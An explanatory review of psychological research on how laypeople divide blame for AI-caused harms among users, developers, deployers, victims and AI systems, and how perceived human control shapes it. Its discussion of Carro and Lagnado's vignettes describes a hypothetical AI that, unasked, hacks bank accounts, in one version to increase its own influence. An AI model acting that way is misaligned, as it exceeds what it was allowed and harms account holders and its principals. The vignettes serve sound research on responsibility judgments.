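# How laypeople judge responsibility for AI harms and how much control they think humans have

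## What do people judge when they judge responsibility, and what is control?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to a death, an injury or a financial loss, people disagree about who is responsible: the person who operated the system (the user), the organisation that put it into service (the deployer), the organisation that built it (the developer), sometimes the victim, and sometimes the system itself. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for two decades about how responsibility should be divided among them, while psychologists study how laypeople, meaning people without professional training in law, ethics or AI, actually divide it. These lay judgments matter in practice. Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense. *In the loop, out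 of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, adds that rules that seem arbitrary to ordinary people risk losing compliance and legitimacy.

Their abstract also gives a useful case. A hospital uses an AI tool for triage, the sorting of incoming patients by urgency. The hospital's board commissioned the tool, its IT staff designed it, and a nurse operates it. The tool ranks one patient as low priority, and the patient dies a preventable death. Who is responsible if the nurse was also, on paper, supervising the tool's rankings?

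### Cause, blame and liability

Responsibility can mean several things. One is causal responsibility, which is how far a party's action or omission brought about the outcome. Here the tool's ranking, the nurse's failure to correct it and the board's decision to install it all contributed. But contributing to a harm doesn't by itself make someone morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, breaks a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few would condemn her for them. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would be morally as well as causally responsible.

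Blame is moral criticism of a party for the harm, which is different from thinking that something wrong has happened. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) observe in *A Theory of Blame* that people can call an act wrong without saying why, but someone who blames a person must be able to give grounds, such as that the person knew, could have stopped it, or had a job that made it their responsibility.

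Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. Liability and blame can each occur without the other. Rude or selfish conduct attracts blame but usually no lawsuit. Under strict liability, the law may hold the manager of a food plant responsible for tainted meat even though he followed every safety precaution, an example from *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000). Some people blame AI systems for harm, but Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in their work with mock jurors that an AI system is not a legal person under current American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone.

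A person can think, without contradicting herself, that an AI triage tool caused a patient's death, that the nurse is not to blame, and that the hospital must pay. If a survey's only question is "Who is responsible?", researchers can't tell which of these judgments her answer expresses.

### Four things called control

Most accounts of blame make it depend on control, but "control" is no clearer than "responsible". Suppose the hospital's protocol requires the nurse to confirm every ranking and allows her to change it. She then has formal authority, which is the right or nominal option to approve, stop or override the system. But suppose a new ranking arrives every few seconds, her screen shows only a name and a colour code, and she has no chance to look at the patient. She then lacks the capacity to intervene, which is the time, information, skill and means to use her authority effectively.

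The nurse has no information to judge the tool's ranking by, so she confirms everything, and the queue ends up in the same order as it would have without her. Her exercised influence, the difference her decisions actually make to what she and the tool do together, is zero. Yet if the patient's family learns that a nurse approved the ranking, they may well believe that she controlled it. Their belief is an example of perceived control, which is how much influence someone thinks a person has over a system or an outcome. The nurse can also be mistaken about her own control.

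*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) contains an older and clearer example of the same separation. Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the terrain, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician was at the controls, but Matthias expects that we would not hold the technician responsible for the loss. That seems right, and the judgment seems easy because the story includes the sandstorm and the delay. The nurse's situation is harder to judge from outside, because someone who hears only that "a nurse confirmed the ranking" doesn't learn how many seconds she had.

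Capacity and influence also don't always occur together. A nurse with ten minutes and a full chart may still approve the ranking out of habit. She then looks much more blameworthy, because she had the capacity and didn't use it. The IT staff may have no say over any individual patient, yet they influence every patient's treatment by choosing how the tool weighs symptoms.

### Alicke's culpable control model

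Alicke, a psychologist at Ohio University, built a general theory of blame around control. He understood control as a person's freedom to bring about behaviour and outcomes they want or avoid those they don't. He divided it according to the links between a person's mind, their behaviour and its consequences.

*Volitional behaviour control* is the link from mind to behaviour, and it depends on whether the person acted on purpose, knowingly and freely. An epileptic seizure removes almost all of this control, while a gun to the head reduces it, since a clerk facing a robber can still try to resist. A rule that the nurse must clear each ranking within seconds would also reduce her control rather than remove it.

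*Causal control* concerns the link from behaviour to consequence. A person has more of it when their contribution was unique, sufficient for the harm and close to it in the chain of events, and less when the harm would have happened anyway. Alicke illustrates this with a 1989 experiment by Wells and Gavanski, in which an employer orders dinner for an employee who dies of an allergic reaction to wine in the dish. Participants gave the employer's choice more causal weight when the other dish he had considered contained no wine than when both did. The equivalent question about the nurse is whether an override would have saved the patient.

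The remaining link, from mind to consequence, concerns *volitional outcome control*, which is whether the person wanted the outcome and whether it came about as foreseen. Someone who foresaw nothing may still be blamed if observers think any reasonable person would have foreseen the outcome. Alicke treats all of these as matters of degree. He adds that observers consider how a person lost control. A man who locks himself out of the house with an appliance running cannot stop the fire, but he is responsible for locking himself out. A hospital board that gave one nurse more rankings than anyone could check would be in a similar position.

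So far the model resembles a legal checklist, but its more distinctive claim is that observers apply the checklist with bias. They react immediately and emotionally to the event and the people in it, sometimes because of irrelevant details such as a person's reputation or attractiveness. A negative reaction leads to what Alicke calls blame validation, in which observers exaggerate how much control the disliked person had, accept weaker evidence, or search for facts that support the blame they already feel.

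If participants in a study of AI harm rate the nurse as both blameworthy and in control, they may have given the higher control rating because they blamed the nurse. A correlation between the two ratings cannot show which judgment came first. An experiment that changes only the nurse's actual power to intervene can show that information about control affects blame, but it would not rule out that blame also affects judgments of control.

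### The Path Model of Blame

Malle and colleagues describe a more orderly process, in which an observer first notices an event that violates a norm, here a preventable death. The observer then considers whether an agent caused it. If no one did, the observer may feel sad or angry but has no one to blame. If someone did, the observer judges whether that person acted intentionally, and the next step depends on the answer.

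For an intentional act, the observer considers the person's reasons. Self-defence lowers blame and a selfish motive raises it. For an unintentional act, the observer considers whether the person *should* have prevented the event (obligation) and *could* have done so (capacity). Capacity is both cognitive (being able to foresee the event) and physical (being able to stop it). Malle and colleagues hold that people blame someone for unintentional harm only when they believe, or tacitly assume, that the person had both obligation and capacity.

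People usually judge obligation first because it takes less information. Everyone knows that a driver must avoid pedestrians, but judging what a particular driver could have done requires facts about their knowledge, skill, tools and opportunity. Malle and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2014 and found that the effect of foreseeability was well supported. They found little direct evidence on obligation because most studies had used stories in which the obligation was not in doubt.

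The early steps are easy to settle in the nurse's case. Her omission played some causal part, she meant no harm, and her role made her responsible for watching the tool. The remaining step is capacity, or whether she was able to act, and outsiders often know nothing about it. If readers learn from a story only that a nurse was supervising, they have to make a tacit assumption about her capacity, and her job is the most obvious basis for it. They can therefore mistake her formal authority, which strictly bears on obligation, for evidence that she was able to act.

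The two models differ on what happens when someone corrects that assumption. If observers learn that the nurse had three seconds and no chart, the Path Model implies that they should blame her much less, because a necessary condition for blame is not met. Malle and colleagues do not deny that emotion plays a role, but they think the social demand to justify blame keeps people fairly attentive to such facts. Alicke expects people to blame by default and to make too little allowance for mitigating circumstances. For example, an observer already angry with the nurse might decide that three seconds was enough.

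### The responsibility gap and its critics

Both theories describe how people actually assign blame, not whether anyone deserves it. Matthias argued that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. He starts from the premise that people can justly be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary machines, because the operating manual explains what the device will do, and control then passes from the manufacturer to the operator. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

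Responsibility is harder to assign when a machine learns, because the machine changes its own rules while it runs. In a neural network, those rules are stored as numerical connection strengths, which no one can read as statements. Matthias gave the example of a Mars vehicle that learns from its own video images which ground is easy to cross, then drives itself into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer wrote a suitable algorithm without errors. Matthias concluded that no one had enough control to take responsibility, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

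He also anticipated the proposal that a human expert check the system's output. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would defeat the purpose, since with enough experts nobody would need the system. The hospital's supervising nurse is a partial remedy, since the tool would save her little work if she assessed every patient as thoroughly as she would without it.

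Critics reply that familiar standards of fault already cover most of these harms. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, whose argument *In the loop, out of sync* summarises, point to negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk). The handbook chapter supports a similar position with the case of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control during the seizure, but he chose to drive knowing the danger, and the chapter treats this as enough to make him responsible. It concedes that a gap may remain where no one could have foreseen the harm.

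The dispute therefore depends largely on how specific foresight has to be. Matthias is right that a designer often cannot predict what a learning system will do in a given case. But his critics need only the weaker claim that people can foresee the *kind* of harm, and people can foresee that a triage tool will sometimes rank a sick patient too low. The critics seem to have the stronger argument in this case, but it applies much more readily to the board and the IT staff than to the nurse. She was negligent only if she failed to take care that she could have taken, so if she had no capacity to intervene, the argument does not justify blaming her.

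Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and finds an abundance of responsibility. He argues that anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against must answer for it, even if they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through pure bad luck and still owes the family an explanation and an acknowledgement. Many of the people behind an autonomous vehicle would be in the same position. This is persuasive about explanations and apologies, but it does not fully answer Matthias. Kiener allows that a person who exercised due diligence can escape blame, so many people could have to answer for a death without any of them being culpable.

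Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that humans can be responsible indirectly and that the missing element is control, so the problem should be called a "control gap". Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies a gap in culpability but accepts gaps in accountability (the duty to explain oneself) and in active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). An overview, *Responsibility gaps*, defines such gaps as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much "robust intuitions" demand. On that definition, experiments on ordinary people have some bearing on whether a gap exists, if ordinary people's intuitions are among those that count.

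### Loops and meaningful human control

People on both sides of this dispute favour arrangements that keep someone in control. The most common way to classify these arrangements is by the human's position relative to the "loop" of automated decisions. With a human *in* the loop, the system's decision takes effect only when a person authorises it. A human *on* the loop watches and intervenes when necessary. With the human *out* of the loop, people cede control once the system is running. The nurse who must confirm each ranking is in the loop, but she would be on the loop if rankings took effect unless she objected.

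These labels describe a person's formal authority, which the person may not be able to use effectively. In 2018, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard, *meaningful human control*, with two requirements. The system must reliably *track* the reasons that the relevant humans would consider morally decisive. For example, a triage tool should respond to the signs of danger that a good clinician would act on. It must also be possible to *trace* the system's behaviour to at least one human who understands its capabilities, limitations and likely effects.

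A hospital can put a nurse in the loop without meeting either requirement. In principle, it could also meet both with no one confirming individual rankings, if the tool were good enough and the people who installed it understood it well. The triage study therefore varied the nurse's role separately from whether the requirements were met. It found, among other things, that laypeople drew little distinction between a nurse in the loop and one only on the loop.

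### How the studies ask

Most evidence on lay blame comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read short invented cases that differ in one or more details and then rate the parties. In the triage research, 260 people each read one of three versions of the story, one for each loop arrangement. Another 520 took part in an experiment with six versions, which crossed the loop arrangements with tracking and tracing. If researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute a difference in average ratings to the detail they changed.

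The form of the rating matters as well. Carro and Lagnado gave 50 participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants scored the user and the system separately, from 0 to 100, on causation, blame and foreseeability. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party, which is close to Alicke's question of whether the harm would have happened anyway. Average blame was 78.4 for the AI system and 45 for the user. The total exceeds 100 because participants could blame one party more without blaming the other less.

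Converted to shares, those two averages give the system about 64% of the blame and the user 36%. If participants also rated a developer at 70 and left the other scores alone, the user's share would drop to 23%, even though they blamed the user as much as before. Shares also hide the overall level of blame, since two parties rated at 20 each get the same even split as two rated at 90 each. The weakness of separate ratings is that participants can rate everyone high without having to say who is more to blame.

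Courts often need percentages of fault because they have to divide damages. Under the American rule of comparative negligence, a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 injury may recover $99,000. Nguyen and colleagues therefore had 199 mock jurors answer true or false on whether the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system each bore any legally relevant fault, and then assign percentages that had to total 100. They use "blame" and "fault" interchangeably for these findings, so their figures don't measure moral criticism alone. They then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the total again among the other three. Jurors had to reassign any share they had given the AI system, whether or not they thought any worse of the parties who received it.

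## Whom do people blame when an AI system causes harm?

People usually blame more than one party for harm caused by an AI system when researchers let them rate several. In most experiments, they assign substantial blame to developers and to the organisations that use the system, and many also blame the system itself. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) asked 2,647 people to investigate a fictional crash at a busy junction. Some read that a taxi driver had hit another car and injured its driver, while others read the same story about a self-driving car. Participants then learned more, including whether the crash was foreseeable and whether the driver had tried to prevent it, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

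The driver's average rating was about 73, with no significant difference between human and machine. The ratings for everyone else depended a great deal on who had been driving:

| Party | Human taxi driver | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi company | 34.8 | 68.4 |
| Driving instructor | 21.1 | not applicable |
| Car's manufacturer | not applicable | 65.7 |
| Car's programmer | not applicable | 70.9 |
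| Injured victim | 20.9 | 26.3 |

Participants put most of the blame on the driver when a human was driving, but when the car drove itself, they blamed three other parties almost as much as the car. They even blamed the victim about five points more when the other car was self-driving. The researchers suspect that people were looking beyond the vehicle for someone to blame, and may also have believed that automated cars drive better than humans. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* similarly found that participants judged all the parties associated with an AI system or robot responsible to a similar degree.

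Blame for the system itself varies much more between studies. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI that hacked bank accounts more than they blamed its user. But in Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), participants who read about an AI that misallocated vaccines or censored news rated its fault at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the programmers' fault at 5.8.

### Human and automated drivers

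Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether people blame a machine more or less than a human who makes the same mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments for *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, the first two in 2017 with US residents recruited online. In the main stories, a car had two drivers, each of which could be a human or a machine. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver watched and had to step in after an error.

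In "bad intervention" crashes, the primary driver was safely on course until the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who swerved. In the first experiment, making this mistake raised a driver's rating by about 64 points on a 100-point scale combining blame and causation, and whether the driver was human made no reliable difference.

In a "missed intervention", the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, so both were at fault. Participants blamed humans more than machines in these cases, by about 17 points in the first two experiments (786 and 382 people) and by 4 points in a third (389 people), where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The gap was 11 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and 2.6 points when the polling company YouGov repeated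 that version with 2,000 people representative of the US population. The YouGov result is the best of these estimates for the general public. The difference is small, but its direction seems reliable because participants blamed humans more in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups.

The gap arose mainly because participants judged a machine less harshly when it shared the car with a human. An automated primary driver scored 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a human did, although it drove the same way in both cases. Awad and colleagues do not settle on a reason. They cite earlier evidence that people prefer voluntary actions to physical causes when explaining an event, but it is unclear whether people see an AI driver as more like a voluntary agent or a physical cause.

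*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found in two experiments that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones, although the second experiment was inconclusive for simple driving situations. Each car had a single driver, either human or automated. In the first experiment 198 people each read six crash stories, and in the second 317 people each read five. The researchers acknowledge that the differences may look small on a 100-point scale. The difficulty of the situation had a much larger effect. In the second experiment, blame averaged about 73 points for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones.

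Participants in the second experiment thought a mistake more likely when a machine was driving, which counts against the idea that people blame machines more because they expect them to drive better. Franklin and colleagues therefore think people may hold machines to a higher standard while doubting that they can meet it. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which lends this idea some support, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

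### A person, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 Americans a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether people fell ill or were spared because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser.

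Participants judged the act equally wrong whether a robot, an employee or a company had done it. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the other two, so "similar blame" is only a rough summary. The agent's knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent did. By the study's measure of effect size, knowledge accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame and the type of agent for about 4%.

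Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people usually blame humans more for worse outcomes. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people become wary of letting the humans behind the robot escape blame. That is plausible, but the effect was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't know.

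*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies, with 628 participants in all, in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously in the same story. The stories covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed an agent that had broken a norm more than one that had followed it, and the difference was no larger for humans than for machines. In the third study, blame for the human reduced blame for the machine, and vice versa.

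### Why the results differ

Most of these results are consistent with people first looking for whoever did something wrong, which is also where the Path Model of Blame begins. When only one party has erred, people blame that party, largely regardless of whether it is a human or a machine. That distinction matters more when both parties have erred or when people know few details. When participants in Stojilović and colleagues' study knew only that there had been a crash, they blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64.0 against 59.8). The difference disappeared once they learned the details.

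*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Awad's result with Franklin's, but the two are compatible because the studies also make different comparisons. Franklin and colleagues compared a human driving alone with a machine driving alone, while Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine who failed together. People can blame a lone machine more than a lone human and still blame the human more when the two share a car. Awad's second experiment supports this reading. A machine scored 75.6 when it was the only driver, 59.5 when it drove with a human monitor and 48.5 when it monitored a human driver.

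Blame might also depend on who acted last. In a bad intervention, the last driver to act is also the only one who erred, so either fact could explain the 64-point effect. Missed interventions separate the two explanations better, because both drivers err and only their positions differ. In those cases, being the secondary driver raised ratings in some experiments and lowered them in others, always by less than 7 points. Having the last chance to prevent a death therefore seems to have little effect by itself, at least when the last driver fails to act rather than acting badly.

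The setting matters too, probably because it affects what people expect a human or a machine to foresee. Stojilović and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and others in which people blamed automated cars more than human drivers in five of six scenarios. The exception involved a car that passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of it. Zhang's explanation was that a human should have realised that a stopped bus often means people are in the road. *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, 2025) also reports evidence that people blame humans more than AI in aviation.

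Finally, participants can only blame the parties listed on the questionnaire. Franklin's participants rated only the driver, so anyone who held a self-driving car's manufacturer responsible could express this only by blaming the car, which may have raised the car's rating. Awad and colleagues asked some people about the car and others about the company that designed it, and the two received similar ratings. Many participants may therefore have been thinking partly of the car's makers when they rated the car.

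### Mind perception

Some people do seem to mean the machine itself when they blame an AI. One explanation is *mind perception*, the attribution of mental capacities to another being or thing. Psychologists commonly divide these capacities into *agency*, the capacity to think, plan and act deliberately, and *experience*, the capacity to feel. If blame depends on what an agent knew and intended, people have more reason to blame a machine that seems to have a mind.

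In Joo's first study, run in early 2022 before ChatGPT was released, 180 people read about incidents based on real events, such as a photo service that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among four parties, on average giving the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. This was only a correlation, so Joo next tried to change how much mind people perceived in the AI.

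In the second study, some of the 163 participants read about an unnamed program, while others read about an AI with a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film. The humanlike description raised the AI's fault rating from 2.4 to 3.0 out of 7. This time participants rated each party separately, and the company's rating did not fall. It rose from 5.6 to 6.0, but the increase was not statistically significant.

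In the third study, 101 people again divided 100% of the blame. Describing the AI as humanlike raised its share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%. Perceiving a mind in the AI appeared to reduce the company's blame only when participants had to take blame from one party to give it to another. Even that evidence is weak, because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and both results were barely significant (p = .04 and .045). Neither would have been significant in an ordinary two-tailed test.

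In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart tested which capacities make people blame a robot more. They gave 347 Americans a version of the farm story with three robots. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". The second had all of these concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what humans think. The third also had something like emotions. Participants blamed the second robot much more than the first, but the emotions made no further difference.

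In Joo's first study, by contrast, perceived experience predicted the AI's share of responsibility more strongly than perceived agency did. The farm experiment is better evidence on this point because it assigned the robots' capacities at random. But the second robot differed from the first in several ways, so the experiment can't show which capacity made people blame it.

Kneer and Stuart also found that participants blamed the farming company slightly less when it used a more capable robot, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .055). They see a risk that companies could shift blame onto sophisticated machines. But participants may simply have thought the company was more careless when it let a robot with no concept of human health choose fertilisers than when it used a better robot.

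### Can a mere tool be responsible?

People can also hold a machine partly responsible while insisting that it is only a tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that can warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The researchers varied whether the assistant was switched on and whether the cars crashed. Participants then rated their agreement that each party was responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

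After a crash, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the AI assistant had been on than if it had been off, and they rated the assistant 47 points more responsible. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated the assistant 137 points more responsible if it had been on, which put it about level with the driver. Participants regarded the assistant as a tool in every version. Whether it spoke or vibrated made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that a humanlike voice led people to hold it responsible.

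A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with a warning device that did not use AI. After a crash, participants rated the device no more responsible if it had been on than if it had been off. They rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the device was on, but this difference was not significant in the study's main analysis. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. The contrast is suggestive, but the AI and the device were tested in separate experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to read about one or the other.

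The apparent contradiction is also weaker for blame than for credit. After a crash, participants rated the active assistant 68 points below the driver. Even if every participant had given the driver with an inactive assistant the maximum of 100, the active assistant's average would have been only 4. On average, participants barely agreed, if at all, that the active assistant was responsible for the crash, though they rejected the idea more firmly when the assistant was switched off. They clearly held the "tool" responsible only when things went well.

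### People who refuse to blame machines

People also disagree about whether blaming a machine makes sense at all, which average ratings don't show. Stuart and Kneer cite experiments by Malle and colleagues in which roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked people for their reasons. Across three studies, 1,153 Americans read about an AI system that rejected a job applicant or gave a hospital patient low priority. They rated the system, its developer and the organisation using it from 0 to 6.

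Participants assigned high blame to both developers and users. Developers received more blame when the system gave a sexist or racist reason for its decision, and users received more when the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that this reflects what each party controls, since developers shape the system's explanations, while users decide whether to adopt it and expose people to its decisions. Discriminatory reasoning hardly changed how much participants blamed the system itself. They blamed each party about as much whether the system gave an ordinary explanation or none.

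The researchers then classified 993 written justifications for the ratings of the AI, some of which fitted more than one category. In 417 of them, participants stressed the machine's role in the decision or explicitly blamed it. In 174, they rejected the idea of blaming a machine, and in 443 they pointed to its programming. Those who rejected the idea gave the AI almost no blame, while those who stressed its role blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. The experimental conditions alone explained 3% of the variation in blame for the AI, compared with 44% when these reasons were included.

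This overstates how much attitudes cause blame, because participants wrote their reasons to justify ratings they had just given. Someone who writes that software can't be blamed is partly restating a low score. The answers still help explain why the machine's average blame rating varies so much between studies. A middling average can come from a group in which some people blame the machine heavily and others refuse on principle to blame it at all. Participants who stressed the machine's role also blamed the developer slightly more than others did.

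### Newer systems and wider samples

Much of this evidence comes from Americans who answered before chatbots were in common use. Stojilović and colleagues had a broader sample, with 26% of participants from the United Kingdom, 16% from South Africa and 11% each from Portugal and Poland. But they recruited only English speakers, all through one online platform, and they pooled the countries in their analysis, so it cannot show whether blame differs by country.

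Qiao and colleagues extended the comparison to a mental health chatbot in 2025. Their 298 participants read about a patient whose clinician recommended either an AI therapist or a human one. The patient consulted the therapist and harmed herself a few hours later. Depending on the version, the therapist was warm, followed a script or was uncaring. Participants blamed the AI and the human equally at each level of empathy, even though they thought the human was better able to foresee the harm when the therapist was scripted or uncaring.

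Participants again treated the other parties differently in the two versions of the story. They blamed an uncaring Ben far more than the founder who had trained him or the clinician who had recommended the service, but they blamed an uncaring BeBetter no more than its designer or the clinician. Total blame across the three was higher in the AI version. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better before "playing with people's lives".

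## Do people still blame humans when the AI chose the harmful act?

People blame a user much less when an AI system chose the harmful act than when the user ordered it, but they still blame the user. They blame a careless developer heavily in both cases. Carro and Lagnado tested this most directly, in five experiments with British and American participants recruited online. All five used versions of the story about the AI that hacks bank accounts, whose user is called Henry Brown.

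In the first experiment, the AI decided on its own to hack. Participants rated it higher than Brown on blame, causation (80.4 against 42.2) and ability to foresee the loss (67.9 against 38.1). Of the explanations they gave in their own words, 26% concerned intention or foresight, 20% concerned autonomy (how far a party made its own decisions), and 18% mentioned the breaking of a moral or legal rule.

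### Three levels of autonomy

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided. In the low-autonomy version, Brown was a malicious user who told the AI to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts" at the bank, so he chose both the goal and the means. In the medium version, he asked only for quick money, and the AI chose hacking. In the high version, he told the AI about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign but made no request. The AI inferred that money would increase its own influence and decided to hack the bank.

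| Who chose what | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Causation: user | Causation: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 86.7 | 47.4 | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.7 | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chose the goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 |

Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people for this experiment, but their three groups add up to 162. Their appendix also gives slightly different low-autonomy blame ratings, 87.2 and 47.1. The difference in ratings is harmless, because the test statistics imply that one analysis included 55 people and the other 54, and one extra person could easily move an average by half a point.

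People blamed Brown 37 points less when the AI chose the means, and blamed the AI 26 points more. Carro and Lagnado attribute this to the AI's greater autonomy. But the two versions also differ in whether Brown meant to commit a crime. Someone who orders an AI to hack a bank is more blameworthy than someone who asks it to get money, regardless of how much freedom the AI had.

The comparison between medium and high autonomy is more informative, because Brown ordered no crime in either version. Carro and Lagnado expected blame to keep shifting as the AI gained autonomy, but both parties' ratings changed by less than one point. Blame seems to depend heavily on who decided on the crime, and much less on whether the AI also chose its own goal. The groups were small, though, and the data are still compatible with a true difference of about 10 points in the AI's blame.

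Brown's average of 49.4 is also oddly high, given that he had only talked about his ambitions. Participants disagreed widely about him, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so the average probably combines people who hardly blamed him with people who blamed him severely.

Autonomy had a more independent effect on blame and credit in older research. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit than a non-autonomous one, even when its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task.

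The wording of the story could also have affected the ratings. When the AI chose the means, participants read that it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) tested this kind of language on 122 American students. Some read that "Dr. A.I." had made an error when it recommended a dangerous cold remedy, while others read that the recommendation "was generated by" the system. The two groups gave the AI almost the same average responsibility rating (49.9 and 49.1 out of 100). Only students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the text presented it as an agent. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 26-point rise.

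### Swapping the roles

In Carro and Lagnado's third experiment, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. In one version the AI told him to infiltrate the bank. In the other it told him only to make money, and he thought of hacking himself. If we combine these results with those of the second experiment, we can compare how much people blamed a human and an AI for doing the same thing:

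| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 86.8 | 57.3 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Asked only for money | 49.7 | 25.9 |
| Chose to hack the bank | 93.9 | 73.8 |

The human received at least 20 points more in every row. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because each row compares two separate experiments, and the second group of participants was about seven years older on average. The story was also stranger when the roles were swapped, because the AI wanted the money for its own political campaign. But the gaps are large and all in the same direction.

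The gap was widest for following orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that a human can refuse an order to commit a crime, while an AI seems bound by its instructions. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) found that when both parties were human, people generally saw the one who carried out the act as its main cause. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with their own results, where participants saw Brown as the main cause when an AI carried out Brown's order.

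This explanation is plausible, but the same gaps could arise if some participants refuse to blame machines at all. Suppose a fifth of them rated the AI at zero for choosing to hack the bank and everyone else blamed it as much as a human. The AI's average rating would be about 75, close to the actual 73.8. Ratings do sometimes split this way. Petersen and Almor's students most often rated the AI at 0, followed by 50 and then 100. The role swap therefore shows that people blame humans more for the same conduct, but not that they do so because they think an AI has less freedom.

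### Adding a developer

The fourth experiment added the company that developed the AI. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had discovered during testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not tested it adequately, and Brown had left it unsupervised to go grocery shopping.

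Participants rated the developer's blame at 77.8 when it had ignored the test results and 82.2 when it had failed to test properly, a difference that was not significant. When the AI chose to hack, they blamed the developer more than the AI (68.5) and far more than Brown (36.4). So the AI's choice reduced blame for the user but not for humans in general. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports a similar shift. Its participants held a human supervisor less responsible when an AI or robot was completely autonomous than when it was supervised, but they held all the other associated parties more responsible.

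Carro and Lagnado also conclude that introducing the developer lowered ratings of the user but not of the AI. In the medium-autonomy story, blame for Brown, the user, fell from 49.7 without a developer to 36.4 with one, a barely significant drop (p = .044). Blame for the AI fell from 73.7 to 68.5, which was not significant. But the two drops did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't establish that introducing the developer affected blame for Brown more than blame for the AI.

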